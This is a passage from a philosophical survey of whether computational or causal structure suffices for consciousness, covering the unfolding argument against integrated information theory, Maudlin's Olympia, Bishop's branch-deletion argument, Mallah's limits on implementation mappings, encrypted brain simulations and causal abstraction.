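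Unfolding a brain in this way would take a new copy of every neuron for each step. With a step every millisecond, a day would require 86.4 million copies of the brain. This is impractical, but far less so than a lookup table, because the number of copies grows only in proportion to the time. A few hundred milliseconds would take only a few hundred copies, although *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unrolling a human brain for that long might need more than astronomical resources.

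Doerig and colleagues argue from four premises:

1. Scientists have to study consciousness through physical measurements, which they base on people's reports of their experience.
2. For every recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and the other way round.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems without examining their internal workings.
4. We cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the basis of consciousness in the brain is what we are trying to discover.

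Theories like IIT are therefore either false or unscientific. They are false by their own standard if they allow that the feedforward twin can be conscious, and unscientific if they rule this out, because no experiment could support doing so.

Suppose a surgeon replaces the part of a man's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The man will still say that he enjoys the sound of the drizzle, and he will give the same answers as before in every experiment on hearing. The mismatch between behavior and consciousness according to IIT can also go the other way. Doerig and colleagues show how to insert a device with any amount of integrated information into a feedforward network, followed by a second network that undoes the device's effect. The outputs stay the same, but according to IIT the system is now highly conscious. With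 a suitable device, it could report seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it was experiencing the smell of ham.

Defenders of IIT accept premise 2. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* infers that an unconscious system could perform any behaviour of a conscious one. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that every recurrent network has a feedforward twin with zero integrated information and the same input-output behaviour over any chosen period. In its smallest example, a network of four noisy units has 0.28 bits of integrated information and its twin has none. Tests that only set the input and read the output cannot tell the two networks apart, however many are run. But if an experimenter also records one internal unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network.

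### Does the argument prove too much?

Doerig and colleagues think that theories about functions escape the dilemma. A global workspace, for example, could be feedforward. Each layer would copy the information to the next, and other processes could read it from any layer. The information would still be widely available, even though no signal travelled in a loop.

Usher and colleagues reply that the argument would rule out these theories too. Different algorithms can compute the same function, just as different circuits can carry out the same algorithm. For example, a programmer can always add 5, or any other number, to the input and subtract it again before continuing. Blockhead is a more drastic example, since it behaves like a person with a global workspace but only consults a table. If behaviour is the only admissible evidence, no experiment could show that the workspace matters. Most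 of cognitive science would then be unscientific, because it tries to discover the processes behind behaviour.

According to Usher and colleagues, defenders of the unfolding argument have answered that if we define a workspace by its function, its lookup table also realizes a workspace. They concede too much, because a lookup table has no set of specialized processes that could share information. It can have a workspace only if "function" just means input-output behaviour, and that makes workspace theory close to behaviourism.

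The fourth premise is the weakest. Usher and colleagues argue that we can use evidence from inside the brain without assuming any particular theory. For example, a researcher could use magnetic pulses to disrupt recurrent activity in part of her own brain and notice whether her experience changed. They add that the cerebellum, whose circuits are largely feedforward, seems to have no particular role in human consciousness. We therefore have some reason to doubt that a feedforward robot is conscious, because it lacks the recurrent activity found in the only beings we are certain are conscious.

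This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a pulse that disrupts a loop also disrupts whatever the loop was doing, and either could cause a change in experience. Doerig and colleagues also suggest that human brains have loops because they save space and energy. In that case, evolution might have produced them even if experience depended only on function.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig raise a further objection in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022). If reports can stay the same while experience varies freely, experience has no influence on reports, and we cannot trust what people say about it. Yet IIT takes its starting points from such reports. A defender can answer that human reports are reliable because human brains have the right structure, even though a system without that structure might make the same reports, but this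 answer already assumes that the structure matters.

Another response is to consider how systems behave when someone interferes with them, as well as their ordinary inputs and outputs. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* notes that unfolded systems then tend to diverge from the originals. Changing the state of the pulse counter's recurrent unit reverses all its later reports, whereas changing the first unit of the unfolded version after it has passed on its result has no effect. This shows that the two differ in structure, which Doerig and colleagues never denied, but it doesn't show that the difference affects experience.

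### What this means for a structural criterion

The unfolding argument does not refute Chalmers's principle, which states only a sufficient condition and so does not imply that a feedforward twin is unconscious. It is also unclear whether the twin is an isomorph. Each neuron has a new physical counterpart at every step, much as a computer with virtual memory may store a number in a new place each time. The twin might therefore share the brain's organization on a loose definition, though probably not under Chalmers's rule that each component must have its own region. *From cacophony to hierarchy* also distinguishes two versions of Lamme's theory, one that requires only a recurrent algorithm and one that requires physical parts to constrain one another. A feedforward chain might satisfy the first but clearly fails the second.

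A necessary and sufficient condition for consciousness must determine whether a behavioural twin, a system with the same inputs and outputs as a conscious person, is conscious. If every such twin counts as conscious, so does Blockhead, which looks up its responses in a table. If the criterion excludes some twins, their claims to be conscious can't refute it, because they would make those claims either way. For the same reason, the claims are no evidence that the twins are conscious, so a criterion based on inputs and outputs is just as hard to test.

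Recordings from inside a system help only to establish its structure, and even that can be difficult. He and colleagues found that when one of four units goes unrecorded, networks whose integrated information differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical data. In one case, an arbitrarily small change in one unit's reliability also reduced a network's integrated information from 1.13 bits to 0.33.

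Thought experiments count more strongly against some structural requirements than others. If the man with the feedforward implant no longer hears anything, he sincerely but wrongly believes that he does, although the part of his brain that forms judgements is intact. Anyone who makes his hearing depend on loops in the replaced region has to accept this, as a biological theorist must in the case of Joe. The objection is much weaker for Blockhead, because it is doubtful that Blockhead judges anything. A criterion could therefore allow many ways of processing sights and sounds while still requiring a particular organization in the parts of a system that form judgements about them.

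## Must parts that never act make a difference?

To have a particular organization, a system needs more than the right activity. Chalmers's strong conditionals also require that it would have behaved correctly in states it never enters. This requirement excludes recordings and Putnam's rock, but it also makes organization depend partly on components that do nothing.

Suppose that in the relay version of the toy network, a pulse is circulating from A to B to C and nobody is pressing the button. Only three of the sixteen cases in the rules ever come up, and no current flows through the wire from the button to A's magnet. If an engineer cuts that wire, the relays go on opening and closing exactly as before. But if someone then pressed the button while C was off, A would no longer come on, so four of the sixteen cases would be wrong. The network has lost its original organization, although nothing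 it is doing has changed. If experience depends on organization, cutting an idle connection in a brain might therefore change what the person is experiencing.

### The laziest possible machine

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that idle parts cannot matter in this way, and that a purely computational theory of consciousness is therefore impossible. He sets out to show that three claims are inconsistent:

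- The sufficiency condition: for any experience, there is a program such that every machine that runs it on the right data, through the right sequence of states, has that experience.
- The necessity condition: only a system that is performing some nontrivial computation has experiences.
- The supervenience thesis: two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it.

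He supports the supervenience thesis with two observations: a toothache happens at a definite time, and stimulating part of a brain produces an experience at the time of the stimulation. He infers that an object that never interacts with a system cannot alter its experience.

Maudlin does not rely on the strangeness of any material. He finds it no more mysterious that water in pipes should produce a toothache than that neurons do. Instead he asks how little a machine could do while still running the program, and builds the answer in stages:

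1. Start with Klara, a Turing machine whose program supposedly produces a toothache. Her tape is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. She reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes by filling or draining it.
2. Rearrange the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them on this run, and give her a map so that she can still find them. If she returns to a trough, put a second one at the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that they share one water level.
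3. Replace Klara with an armature, a mechanical arm that travels once along the row. It drains some troughs by striking a rod and fills others from a hose, making the same changes in the same order as Klara.
4. Fix a float in each trough at the level the water will have when the armature arrives. A latch holds the float in place and releases it only as the armature passes.
5. Chain each float to its own copy of Klara. A block of wood between the gears holds the copy in the state Klara would have reached by that step. If a float moves, it pulls out the block, the copy takes over and the armature stops.

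For a run of four steps, the machine might work like this:

| Step | Trough when the armature arrives | What the armature does | Float |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | drains it | stays up |
| 1 | full | leaves it alone | stays up |
| 2 | empty | fills it | stays down |
| 3 | empty, because a pipe joins it to the trough from step 0 | fills it | stays down |

Maudlin calls this machine Olympia. It needs five copies of Klara, one for each step and one to carry on afterwards. He counts Olympia as being in a given program state if an unblocked copy of Klara is in that state, or if the armature is passing the trough for a step at which Klara would have been in that state. Whatever the troughs contain, Olympia goes through the right states and makes the right changes, so it satisfies the strong conditionals.

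Chalmers's other defences do not obviously exclude Olympia. Each trough has its own region of space. The number of copies grows only in proportion to the length of the run, so he can't dismiss Olympia as too large to fit in the universe, as he could with the machine that triples its contents at every step.

### Gears that hang in the air

When Olympia runs on the expected tape, the armature moves and the latches open. Everything else, including the floats, the chains and the copies of Klara, stays still. The sufficiency condition implies that Olympia has a toothache. The necessity condition implies that the armature without the copies has none, because it would do the same thing whatever the troughs contained. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so the supervenience thesis implies that the experience is the same too.

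Someone might reply that the activity does differ, because different things would have happened if the tape had been different. Maudlin answers with a pinball machine in which a ball, launched in a certain way, always follows the same path. Removing pins that the ball never touches changes where other shots would go, but a physicist would explain this shot the same way as before.

He then makes a much smaller change to Olympia, hanging a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara, where it touches nothing. If a float pulled out the wooden block, the gears would now jam on the metal. Olympia no longer satisfies the strong conditionals, so on the computational theory her toothache should be gone. The chains could instead rust a little more on each run, until one day they would snap if a float pulled them. The theory implies that the toothache would stop on that day, although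 no chain has ever moved.

The same problem arises for brains. Maudlin imagines a device that records every neuron's firing and finds exactly the same pattern in someone's brain on two occasions. Researchers would infer that the person had the same experience both times. But a computationalist would first have to check whether anyone had cut an unused synapse in between, because the cut might have left the person unconscious on the second occasion.

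This example is less damaging to Chalmers than to the theory Maudlin describes. Cutting a synapse changes the brain's organization, but the principle of organizational invariance gives only a sufficient condition, so the new organization may support the same experience. It is harder to say what happens if the cuts continue until no unused connections are left.

### Deleting the unused branches

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, builds his argument on such a series. He begins with Alan Turing's example of a wheel that turns a third of a circle every second unless someone applies a brake. The wheel's next position depends on the brake, so its table of states has branches. But if the brake stays off, the wheel cycles through positions 1, 2 and 3 in order. A car's mileage counter matches this sequence under a mapping like Putnam's. Once the input is fixed, any program reduces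 to an unbranching sequence in the same way.

Bishop imagines two robots looking at a red square. R1's program has the fine-grained organization of a conscious system. R2 gets the same sequence of states from a rock or a counter, under such a mapping. Bishop then deletes, one at a time, the branches of R1's program that don't run while the square stays red. An instruction such as "if the square is red do this, otherwise do that" becomes "do this". R1 keeps reporting a red square after each deletion.

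Neighbouring robots in the series differ only by a branch that neither of them uses. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting such a branch could dim an experience, so he concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experiences. If R1 is conscious, so is every rock, which he takes as a reason to reject functionalism. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, a 2006 conference talk, presents his argument as a dilemma. On a weak notion of computation, what a system computes depends too much on the observer to explain consciousness. A strongly causal notion avoids this problem, but it makes what a system computes depend partly on branches the system never uses.

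The last robot in the series is not yet R2, though. Its processor and memory still act on each other in a pattern not found among the parts of a rock. An instruction to add the numbers in two memory cells has no branches, yet its result depends on what the cells contain. To turn the program into a pure replay, a programmer would also have to replace "add these" with, say, "write 5". The processor would then no longer read the two cells, which changes what actually happens and not only what would have happened in other circumstances.

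Likewise, if a surgeon cut every synapse in a woman's brain that she would not use in the next minute, the remaining neurons would still make one another fire, whereas the frames of a film do not affect one another. Bishop's series therefore supports the claim that idle parts do not matter, but it does not extend to recordings or rocks.

### Does Fading Qualia lead to the same place?

Bishop describes his argument as a variation on Fading Qualia. In both arguments, a series of small changes turns a conscious system into one whose consciousness is in doubt, and it seems incredible that experience could vanish or fade along the way. Someone who accepts Chalmers's argument might therefore seem obliged to accept Bishop's.

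But the two arguments rule out fading for different reasons. Chalmers relies on Joe, who keeps all his abilities and would be badly wrong about his own experience if it faded. Bishop's robots lose abilities at every step. Halfway along, a robot still reports a red square, but it might do the same if the square turned blue or someone asked it to count to ten. It becomes less and less reasonable to credit the robots with beliefs about their experience, so fading need not leave a rational being mistaken. Bishop's argument instead rules out fading by assuming that unused branches cannot affect experience, which a defender of the Fading Qualia argument can reject without contradiction.

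Maudlin suspects that the two are harder to separate. He thinks people find a conscious silicon brain plausible because its pattern of activity would be the same as ours. But if an untouched piece of metal can end a toothache, he argues, we can't be sure what replacing axons with copper wires would do. This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on activity alone, but Chalmers can answer that his chips preserve both what the neurons do and what they would have done in other circumstances.

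A different series of replacements challenges Chalmers more strongly. In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah discusses replacing the components of a brain with parts that play back a fixed sequence of outputs, correct only for what actually happens. Suppose a surgeon does this to a woman's visual cortex while she looks at a tomato. The rest of her brain keeps its organization, so she can still reason, and she believes she is seeing vivid red. If the playback cannot support experience, she is mistaken in much the same way as Joe. If it can, her visual cortex does not need to satisfy the strong conditionals.

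Consistency does limit what a defender of Fading Qualia can say here. The best option is probably to accept that she still sees red, and to insist on the strong conditionals only for the parts of her brain that form judgements. If the surgeon also replaced those parts, her beliefs would disappear, so no one would be left who could hold a false belief.

### When only part of a brain is left

Mallah chooses the other option and accepts that the woman is mistaken. He defends this with a thought experiment in which the surgeon removes components without replacing them. By extraordinary luck, the rest of the brain keeps receiving exactly the signals that the missing components would have sent. Its activity is therefore the same as if the brain were whole, and it can never register that anything has changed.

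The remaining part eventually becomes too small to think, so the person's consciousness must shrink during the procedure. At some stage, the parts responsible for colour vision are gone. Mallah concludes that people are not always good judges of their own experience, and adds that we seldom notice how little detail we see at the edges of our vision. We could also replace the missing components with parts that send the right signals but cannot support consciousness. The remaining normal brain would then be in the same situation as before, so its failure to notice a change would not show that the new parts were conscious.

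This removes the threat to strong conditionals, but it also defeats the Fading Qualia argument. Mallah accepts that computationalism loses one of the arguments for it. The loss would be serious for Chalmers, because the replacement arguments are his main support for the principle of organizational invariance.

Chalmers need not concede so much, because Mallah assumes that the experience of colour belongs to the parts that process colour and not to the parts that use their results. If the experience depends instead on colour information being available to the rest of the brain, the lucky signals will preserve it. It will fade only when the surgeon starts removing the parts that use this information, and the patient's ability to form judgements will fade with it. The thought experiment shows that consciousness can shrink without the remaining neurons registering it, but not that a fully rational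 person is deceived along the way.

### What idle parts contribute

Chalmers answers arguments like Bishop's by saying that sensitivity to other inputs is part of what makes something a cognitive system. He denied that a wind-up toy could be one for this reason, and he says the same of a videotape of a person's life. In discussion with Bishop, he objected that R2 merely acts like a clockwork toy.

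Bishop replies that insensitivity alone cannot remove experience. Suppose a fault makes R1's frame store, the memory that holds its camera image, permanently show a red square. R1 now reports red whatever is in front of it, but its program is unchanged and reads the same data as before, so its experience should be the same. R1 still differs from R2 because it would respond if an engineer changed the contents of the frame store, just as a blind person's brain would respond if something stimulated the visual cortex. The fault cuts R1 off from the world without altering its internal organization, whereas deleting branches does alter that organization.

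Another objection is that sensitivity matters more for some mental properties than for others. Maudlin agrees that a person's intelligence seems to depend on what she would do in other situations, but he sees a toothache as something that happens at a certain time. He doubts that the requirement is safe even for intelligence. He imagines an Olympia whose armature solves a problem. The requirement implies that she solves it intelligently if the extra pieces of metal are out of the way, but stupidly if they are moved a few centimetres to where they would jam the gears, even though her movements are exactly the same. We distinguish a student who works out an answer from one who recites it, but those students differ in what they actually do.

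Mallah defends idle parts more directly, on the grounds that they still obey the laws of physics. An idle gear stands still because no net force acts on it, and it would turn if one did. Such dispositions are real features of the machine as it is now, just as a glass is fragile even when nothing touches it. Maudlin grants that they depend on the machine's whole physical state. A computationalist who rejects his supervenience thesis can therefore still believe that experience depends entirely on physical facts, as long as these include facts about what the parts would do. This defense doesn't explain why the dispositions of a gear that plays no part in a run should matter to an experience such as a toothache.

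Mallah also tries to reduce the number of cases in which idle parts matter. In one case, a computer has a "straightjacket", an external monitor that would force the computer back to a set sequence if it ever departed from it. It never does, so the monitor never acts. The computer and monitor together have the wrong dispositions, but we can leave the monitor out of the mapping and treat anything it might do as an input. Under that mapping, the computer runs its normal program. A computer that would blow a fuse in certain states may also be close enough to an ordinary one to have the same experience.

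We might also treat the pieces of metal in Olympia as outside interference, but Mallah warns against stretching this too far. Suppose a row of switches happens to show the right answer to a problem. If Bob came by, he would work out the answer and reset the switches, but he isn't coming. With his help, the switches would have shown the right answer to other problems too, but they compute nothing. Mallah gives no general rule for how far a machine can depart from the full requirement before it becomes like the switches.

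### Looking for real causes

Another response is to deny that Olympia computes. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that in a real computation the input must be an active cause of what the machine does. When Klara lowers a float into a trough, the water level determines which gears turn next, but Olympia's armature moves on without any push from the water. On this view, she has no toothache whether or not the pieces of metal are moved.

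This deals with Olympia but not with the cut synapse. A critic could put the piece of metal into Klara herself, next to a gear that she doesn't use on this run. The water is still an active cause of everything she does. If she still computes, she does so without satisfying all the strong conditionals. If she no longer computes, an untouched piece of metal has again ended a toothache. Barnes's condition therefore solves the whole problem only if it replaces some of the strong conditionals.

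Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, relaxes the conditionals themselves. He argues that computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing, and that a system can run a program on some possible inputs but not others. Idle structure would then not be needed. Klara with one jammed gear would still be running her program, and the relay network with the cut wire would still be running its own as long as nobody pressed the button.

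In *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, Bartlett (2012) argues that Klein's attempt to save computational theories fails. One difficulty is saying how few inputs a machine must be able to handle to count as running a program. If a single input is enough, we need some other reason to exclude the armature and the recording. Klein's emphasis on the material that does the work suggests a reason, since the armature has no disposition to respond to the water. In *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, Klein instead accepts that Olympia computes. He classes machines that merely reproduce a programmed series of changes with Turing's O-machines, which can consult an "oracle" that supplies answers without working them out. Olympia would then have little bearing on arguments that rely on the architecture of an ordinary Turing machine.

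Accounts based on active causes also have trouble with parts that matter by staying silent. In the neural version of the toy network, B makes C fire unless A inhibits C. While the pulse circulates, C fires because B does, and A contributes only by doing nothing. If silence doesn't count as a cause, the network is indistinguishable on this run from a plain ring of three neurons without inhibition. If A's silence counts, that is presumably because C would not have fired if A had, which is another claim about something that never happened.

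### What each answer costs

The table shows whether several systems count as sharing the relevant organization of the original brain or program under three possible requirements.

| System | Satisfies every strong conditional | Goes through the right sequence of states | Its parts actually cause one another's states in the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain with an unused synapse cut | No | Yes | Yes |
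| Olympia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Olympia with the extra pieces of metal | No | Yes | No |
| A recording of a brain | No | Yes | No |
| Putnam's rock | No | Yes | Probably not |

Someone who keeps all the strong conditionals has to accept that two systems could do exactly the same things and still have different experiences because of parts that never act. The principle of organizational invariance does not by itself imply this for a single cut synapse, but the conclusion becomes hard to avoid once enough idle connections are gone. The principle would also apply to Olympia, which would then have a toothache while an arm passed over some troughs.

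Dropping the strong conditionals altogether has worse consequences. If the right sequence of states were enough for consciousness, replaying a recording of someone's brain states during a toothache would produce another toothache, and a rock whose states could be mapped onto the same sequence would have that toothache too.

Requiring actual causes among the parts gives the most believable answers, but the problem of silence suggests that we cannot define the right causes without saying what would have happened otherwise. Maudlin leaves room for such claims, since he allows that a conscious system may need the right dispositions, provided that its physical activity directly supports them. He compares Olympia to a film, with each blocked copy of Klara as a still frame from a process that never takes place. In a brain, the neurons that are firing now would also have responded if the signals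 had been different. In Olympia, the armature carries out all the activity, and separate machinery that takes no part in it supplies almost all the dispositions. Requiring the same parts to carry out the activity and supply the dispositions would exclude Olympia and the recording. If the requirement allowed for degrees, a brain could still meet it after losing an unused synapse, but we would have to specify how many dispositions a brain could lose before its experience changed.

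## Can a limit on the mapping separate simulations from false implementations?

We have to choose a mapping between a machine's physical states and the formal ones before we can ask whether its parts cause one another's states in the right pattern. Several writers have tried to say which mappings are legitimate. A good limit would exclude rocks and clocks, keep a computer that simulates a brain, and have some justification besides giving these results.

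### A stored state and a counter

A useful test case is the machine that badtheatre described, which only stores a program's starting state and counts upwards. Its states match those of any reversible computation one to one. A computation is reversible if each state could have come from only one earlier state. For example, a program that replaces a pair of numbers (a, b) with (b, a + b) at every step is reversible because we can recover the previous pair by subtraction.

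| Count | Stored pair | We map this to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1, 1 | (1, 2) |
| 2 | 1, 1 | (2, 3) |
| 3 | 1, 1 | (3, 5) |

In general, let G be the program's rule. If the machine holds the starting state s and the count n, we map it to Gⁿ(s), the result of applying G to s n times. When the counter moves on, we map the machine to Gⁿ⁺¹(s), which is the program's next state. The strong conditionals also hold, even though the machine never adds the two numbers. If an engineer changed the stored pair to (2, 5) at count 3, we would map the machine to (12, 19) and then to (19, 31), as the program requires.

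This is a version of the clock and dial, with the stored state as the dial. It is a harder test than Putnam's rock because the mapping is so simple. The program could also be a reversible simulation of a brain. badtheatre intuited that running such a simulation would produce consciousness, but keeping a static copy of it next to a counter would not.

### A scale that tests for primes

Chalmers's rule that each component must have its own region excludes the counter, since both numbers depend on the same stored pair and the same count. However, Mallah describes an ordinary device that satisfies the rule and still seems to be a false implementation.

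A weighing scale could have eight marked spots and one weight for each spot, of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 grams. Every combination of weights has a different total, so the pointer's position shows which weights are on the scale. We can then read the spots as the digits of a binary number and map each pointer position to "prime" or "not prime".

We can also choose, for each spot, whether a weight stands for 1 or for 0. Suppose an empty spot means 1 for the 16-gram and 1-gram weights, and 0 for the others. The empty scale then represents 00010001, which is 17, so we map the pointer's resting position to "prime". Adding the 2-gram weight gives 19, and adding the 4-gram weight instead gives 21, so we map the first of those positions to "prime" and the second to "not prime". This works for all 256 combinations, and the spots and the pointer occupy separate regions.

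The scale does once what the machine that triples its contents does at every step. That machine soon outgrows the universe, but a single step takes little space. Mallah also doubts that a definition of computation should mention space at all, any more than it should mention energy. In quantum physics, for instance, the positions of a computer's parts might overlap without disturbing the computation.

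He thinks the scale fails because its pointer preserves too much information. His proposal, which he calls basic independence, limits what we could learn from the physical state that we map to a component:

- *The rule about the past.* The physical state must not reveal the earlier values of the components that determined the present one, unless the formal value alone reveals them.
- *The rule about the present.* The physical state must not reveal the present values of the other components.

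The rule about the past excludes the scale because the pointer's position reveals which number was on it, whereas the answer "prime" does not. A real prime tester could use a lamp that shows only whether the number is prime.

A device with a 256-position dial and a lamp that comes on at the first 54 positions shows why Mallah needs the rule about the present. There are 54 primes below 256, so we can map those positions to the primes and the remaining positions to the other numbers. The lamp then comes on exactly when the number is prime. It doesn't reveal which number the dial represents, so the device satisfies the rule about the past. But if we treat the number's eight binary digits as separate components, each digit depends on the dial's position, which also reveals the other seven. The rule about the present therefore excludes this device.

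Together the rules exclude the clock and dial, the machine that triples, and the stored state with a counter, at least when the computation has several interacting parts. They also exclude the simpler imitation in which every region copies the others once and then counts, because each region's contents reveal the states of all the components. This exclusion doesn't rely on tampering.

Mallah accepts that a clock implements a single bit that switches between 0 and 1, even though a clock only moves forwards. He considers this harmless because the bit could not be an input to a more interesting computation unless something in the system actually went back and forth.

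### Would a simulated brain pass?

Mallah does not test his rules on a simulated brain, but the simplest kind of simulation should satisfy them. If each neuron has a fixed memory cell that holds only 1 for firing or 0 for silent, you can't learn anything about the other neurons from the cell except what follows from whether its own neuron is firing.

The chemistry of a real neuron probably carries traces of which neighbours have been active, so on a strict reading of the rule about the past, a brain might fail to implement its own neural organization. If a pointer's exact position depends slightly on information the rule forbids, Mallah allows us to divide its positions into ranges and map each range to one value. This could help with brains, because all the states in which a neuron fires could count as one range. The scale would still not qualify, because the positions for primes and for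 other numbers alternate too often.

The quicker simulation of two neurons, which uses a pointer to record which pair of memory cells is current, raises another difficulty. Unlike Chalmers's strict rule, Mallah's rule about the present lets the neurons share the pointer, since the pointer alone reveals neither neuron's state. But the program leaves old values in the cells it is not using, and B's new state is always a copy of A's old state, so A's old cell reveals B's current state. Taken literally, the rule excludes this simulation but would admit it if the program wiped the old cells after each round, and it is hard to believe that consciousness depends on whether they are wiped. Mallah's allowance for irrelevant detail might solve the problem, if it covers whole groups of memory cells as well as single pointers.

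Mallah loosens the rules further with an idea he calls inheritance. For example, a board might have eight rows of eight lamps, with exactly one lit. The lit lamp's row and column seem independent, but each depends on all 64 lamps, so the rule about the present would not let us treat them as separate components. Exchanging the contents of two columns, however, would leave the lit lamp in the same row, so Mallah says that the row number "inherits" the row labels and "disinherits" the column labels. When we test whether two components are independent, he lets us disregard what we could learn from a component's physical basis through labels that the component disinherits. The row and the column then count as independent.

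This does not apply to 64 lamps in a single line. Someone could number them as if they formed eight rows of eight, but those rows would exist only in the numbering.

The line of lamps is a problem for what Mallah calls the simulation principle. Under this principle, if a physical system implements one computation, and that computation implements another, the system implements both. Anyone who thinks simulations can be conscious needs something like it, because a program that simulates a brain may run on a virtual machine, which is itself a program. But if we could relabel the line as a board, the board would implement a separate row and column, while the line would not. Mallah therefore requires the labels to come from structure that the system really has.

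That requirement may be too strict. Under it, a Turing machine with one long tape could never implement a square grid of cells, even if its program treated the tape as a grid. Mallah suggests that structure can also come from the rules for how the parts affect one another. If each part responds only to its neighbours on an imaginary grid, the parts count as a grid, even if the wires between them are tangled. He calls this *transference*, and warns that anyone who uses it must check that it doesn't allow trivial systems to qualify. He does not think we generally need it for mappings from a brain to a network of neurons.

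Mallah's two basic rules classify the test cases better than Chalmers's rule about regions. They are also sensible, because they exclude the information that someone would need to do the computing through the mapping. The exceptions are less principled. Each fits the example that motivated it, but together they do not settle how much irrelevant detail we may ignore or when transference has gone too far.

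### Short mappings and cheap mappings

A more direct approach is to limit how complicated a mapping can be. In the discussion of badtheatre's post, one participant suggested looking at the mapping's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Putnam's mapping for the rock would be extremely long, since it has to specify every physical state the rock passed through. But the mapping for the stored state and counter is short, since it only applies the program's rule as many times as the counter shows. A limit on length would therefore exclude the rock and probably admit the counter.

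A limit on the work needed to apply the mapping does better. Looking up a simulated neuron in a fixed memory cell takes the same small amount of work at every step. To interpret the counter, we generally have to run the program from the beginning, so finding the state of a simulated brain after an hour of its life requires simulating the whole hour. The limit therefore excludes the counter unless the program has a shortcut. The program that adds pairs of numbers has one, since we can reach roughly the thousandth pair in only ten stages by repeatedly doubling the number of steps.

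Deciding how much work to allow is harder. badtheatre's post was prompted by a thought experiment about Rule 110, a cellular automaton consisting of a row of cells. badtheatre recalled a dispute over whether Rule 110 counted as able to run any program when its simulations were exponentially slower than the originals. Researchers later found a way to run programs on it with much less slowdown, but the slow version is still a useful test case. Suppose that each step of a simulated brain takes twice as long as the one before. Fifty steps would then take about 10¹⁵ steps of the automaton. A functionalist who accepts that a duplicate can run slowly has little reason to deny that this simulation would be conscious.

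We might require that applying the mapping take less work than running the original program. This could exclude the slowed simulation, because finding the relevant cells in such a huge row might take more work than running the program. We might instead require that applying the mapping take less work than the machine has done. The slowed simulation would then pass, but so would a counter that ticked 10¹⁵ times, because we could run fifty steps of the original program ourselves and still be well within that limit. Neither requirement reliably admits the slowed simulation while excluding the counter.

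### A mind that nobody can decode

Encryption separates the work of applying a mapping from the work of finding it. With *fully homomorphic encryption*, a computer can calculate with coded data without decoding them. The owner sends coded numbers, and the computer returns a coded answer that the owner can read with a secret key. Craig Gentry proposed the first such scheme in his 2009 doctoral thesis. In *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis…*, a blog post that also covers encryption and brain uploading, Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with a thought experiment in which someone encrypts a simulation of your brain in this way and hides the only copy of the key. To everyone else, the computer seems to be turning random strings into other random strings.

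jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that if an ordinary simulation is conscious, the encrypted one is too:

1. Suppose the key is next to the computer. The encryption is then only another layer of software. It would be strange if a company could get all the work of its simulated employees, including papers about consciousness, and spare them the experience of working just by encrypting them.
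2. Move the key away one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year from the computer. It would be odd if consciousness stopped at a certain centimetre and returned when someone moved the key back.
3. Destroy the key. An event a light-year away should not make an immediate difference to what the computer experiences.

Someone who accepts that ordinary simulations are conscious could reject the first step, but would have to explain why this layer of software matters when others do not. The later steps are harder to reject because they change nothing in the computer.

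The conclusion has the surprising consequence that the encrypted mind would know what it believed, while an observer who knew the complete physical state of the universe could not feasibly work it out. In a comment on the post, J Bostock finds this unsurprising, since knowing the physical state of a brain need not make its contents easy to compute. Bostock's view is reasonable, because something can be a fact about the computer even if it is practically impossible to discover.

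A limit on the mapping should not depend on how hard the mapping is to find. If it did, destroying the last copy of an encrypted brain simulation's key could stop the computer running it from implementing the brain's organization, even though the computer itself had not changed. If we limit only the length of the mapping and the computation needed to apply it, the encrypted simulation can meet the limit, because the mapping can include the key.

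Mallah's rules might give a different result. If a simple cipher flips some of the memory cells, each cell still encodes only its own value, so the simulation satisfies the rules. In a more elaborate scheme, a coded value may contain information about the values that went into it, and the rule about the past might exclude the simulation.

Even if we agreed on what to measure, we would still have to choose a cutoff. It is hard to see why a mapping with a million instructions should be legitimate and one with a million and one should not. We could say instead that implementation comes in degrees. But if consciousness depends on implementation, then consciousness would presumably come in degrees too, and Chalmers is reluctant to accept borderline cases of consciousness.

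### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same choice when they ask which algorithm a network uses, and many rely on *causal abstraction*. They describe the network and the algorithm each as a set of variables that affect one another. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for a suitable range of changes to the network, the results match those of the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables.

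*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses this idea to define implementation. We may first translate the network's variables into new ones without losing information, and then group the new variables to match those of the algorithm. The translation is necessary because trained networks tend to spread information over many units. For example, one network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, with the objects matching in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. Researchers could not find separate groups of units that made the first two comparisons, but they did find these comparisons when they used weighted sums of units as variables.

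A strict rule about separate regions would therefore miss an algorithm that the network appears to use. This is less of a problem for a neuron-by-neuron description of a brain, since each neuron has its own place. It is more of a problem if the organization relevant to consciousness is coarser and the brain spreads each component over many neurons.

However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, every network implements every algorithm if we put no limit on the mapping. Roughly, the network has to give the right answers, be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and lose almost no information from one layer to the next. The result resembles Chalmers's argument about the zero machine and the prime tester. An unrestricted mapping can supply any internal process once the inputs and outputs are right.

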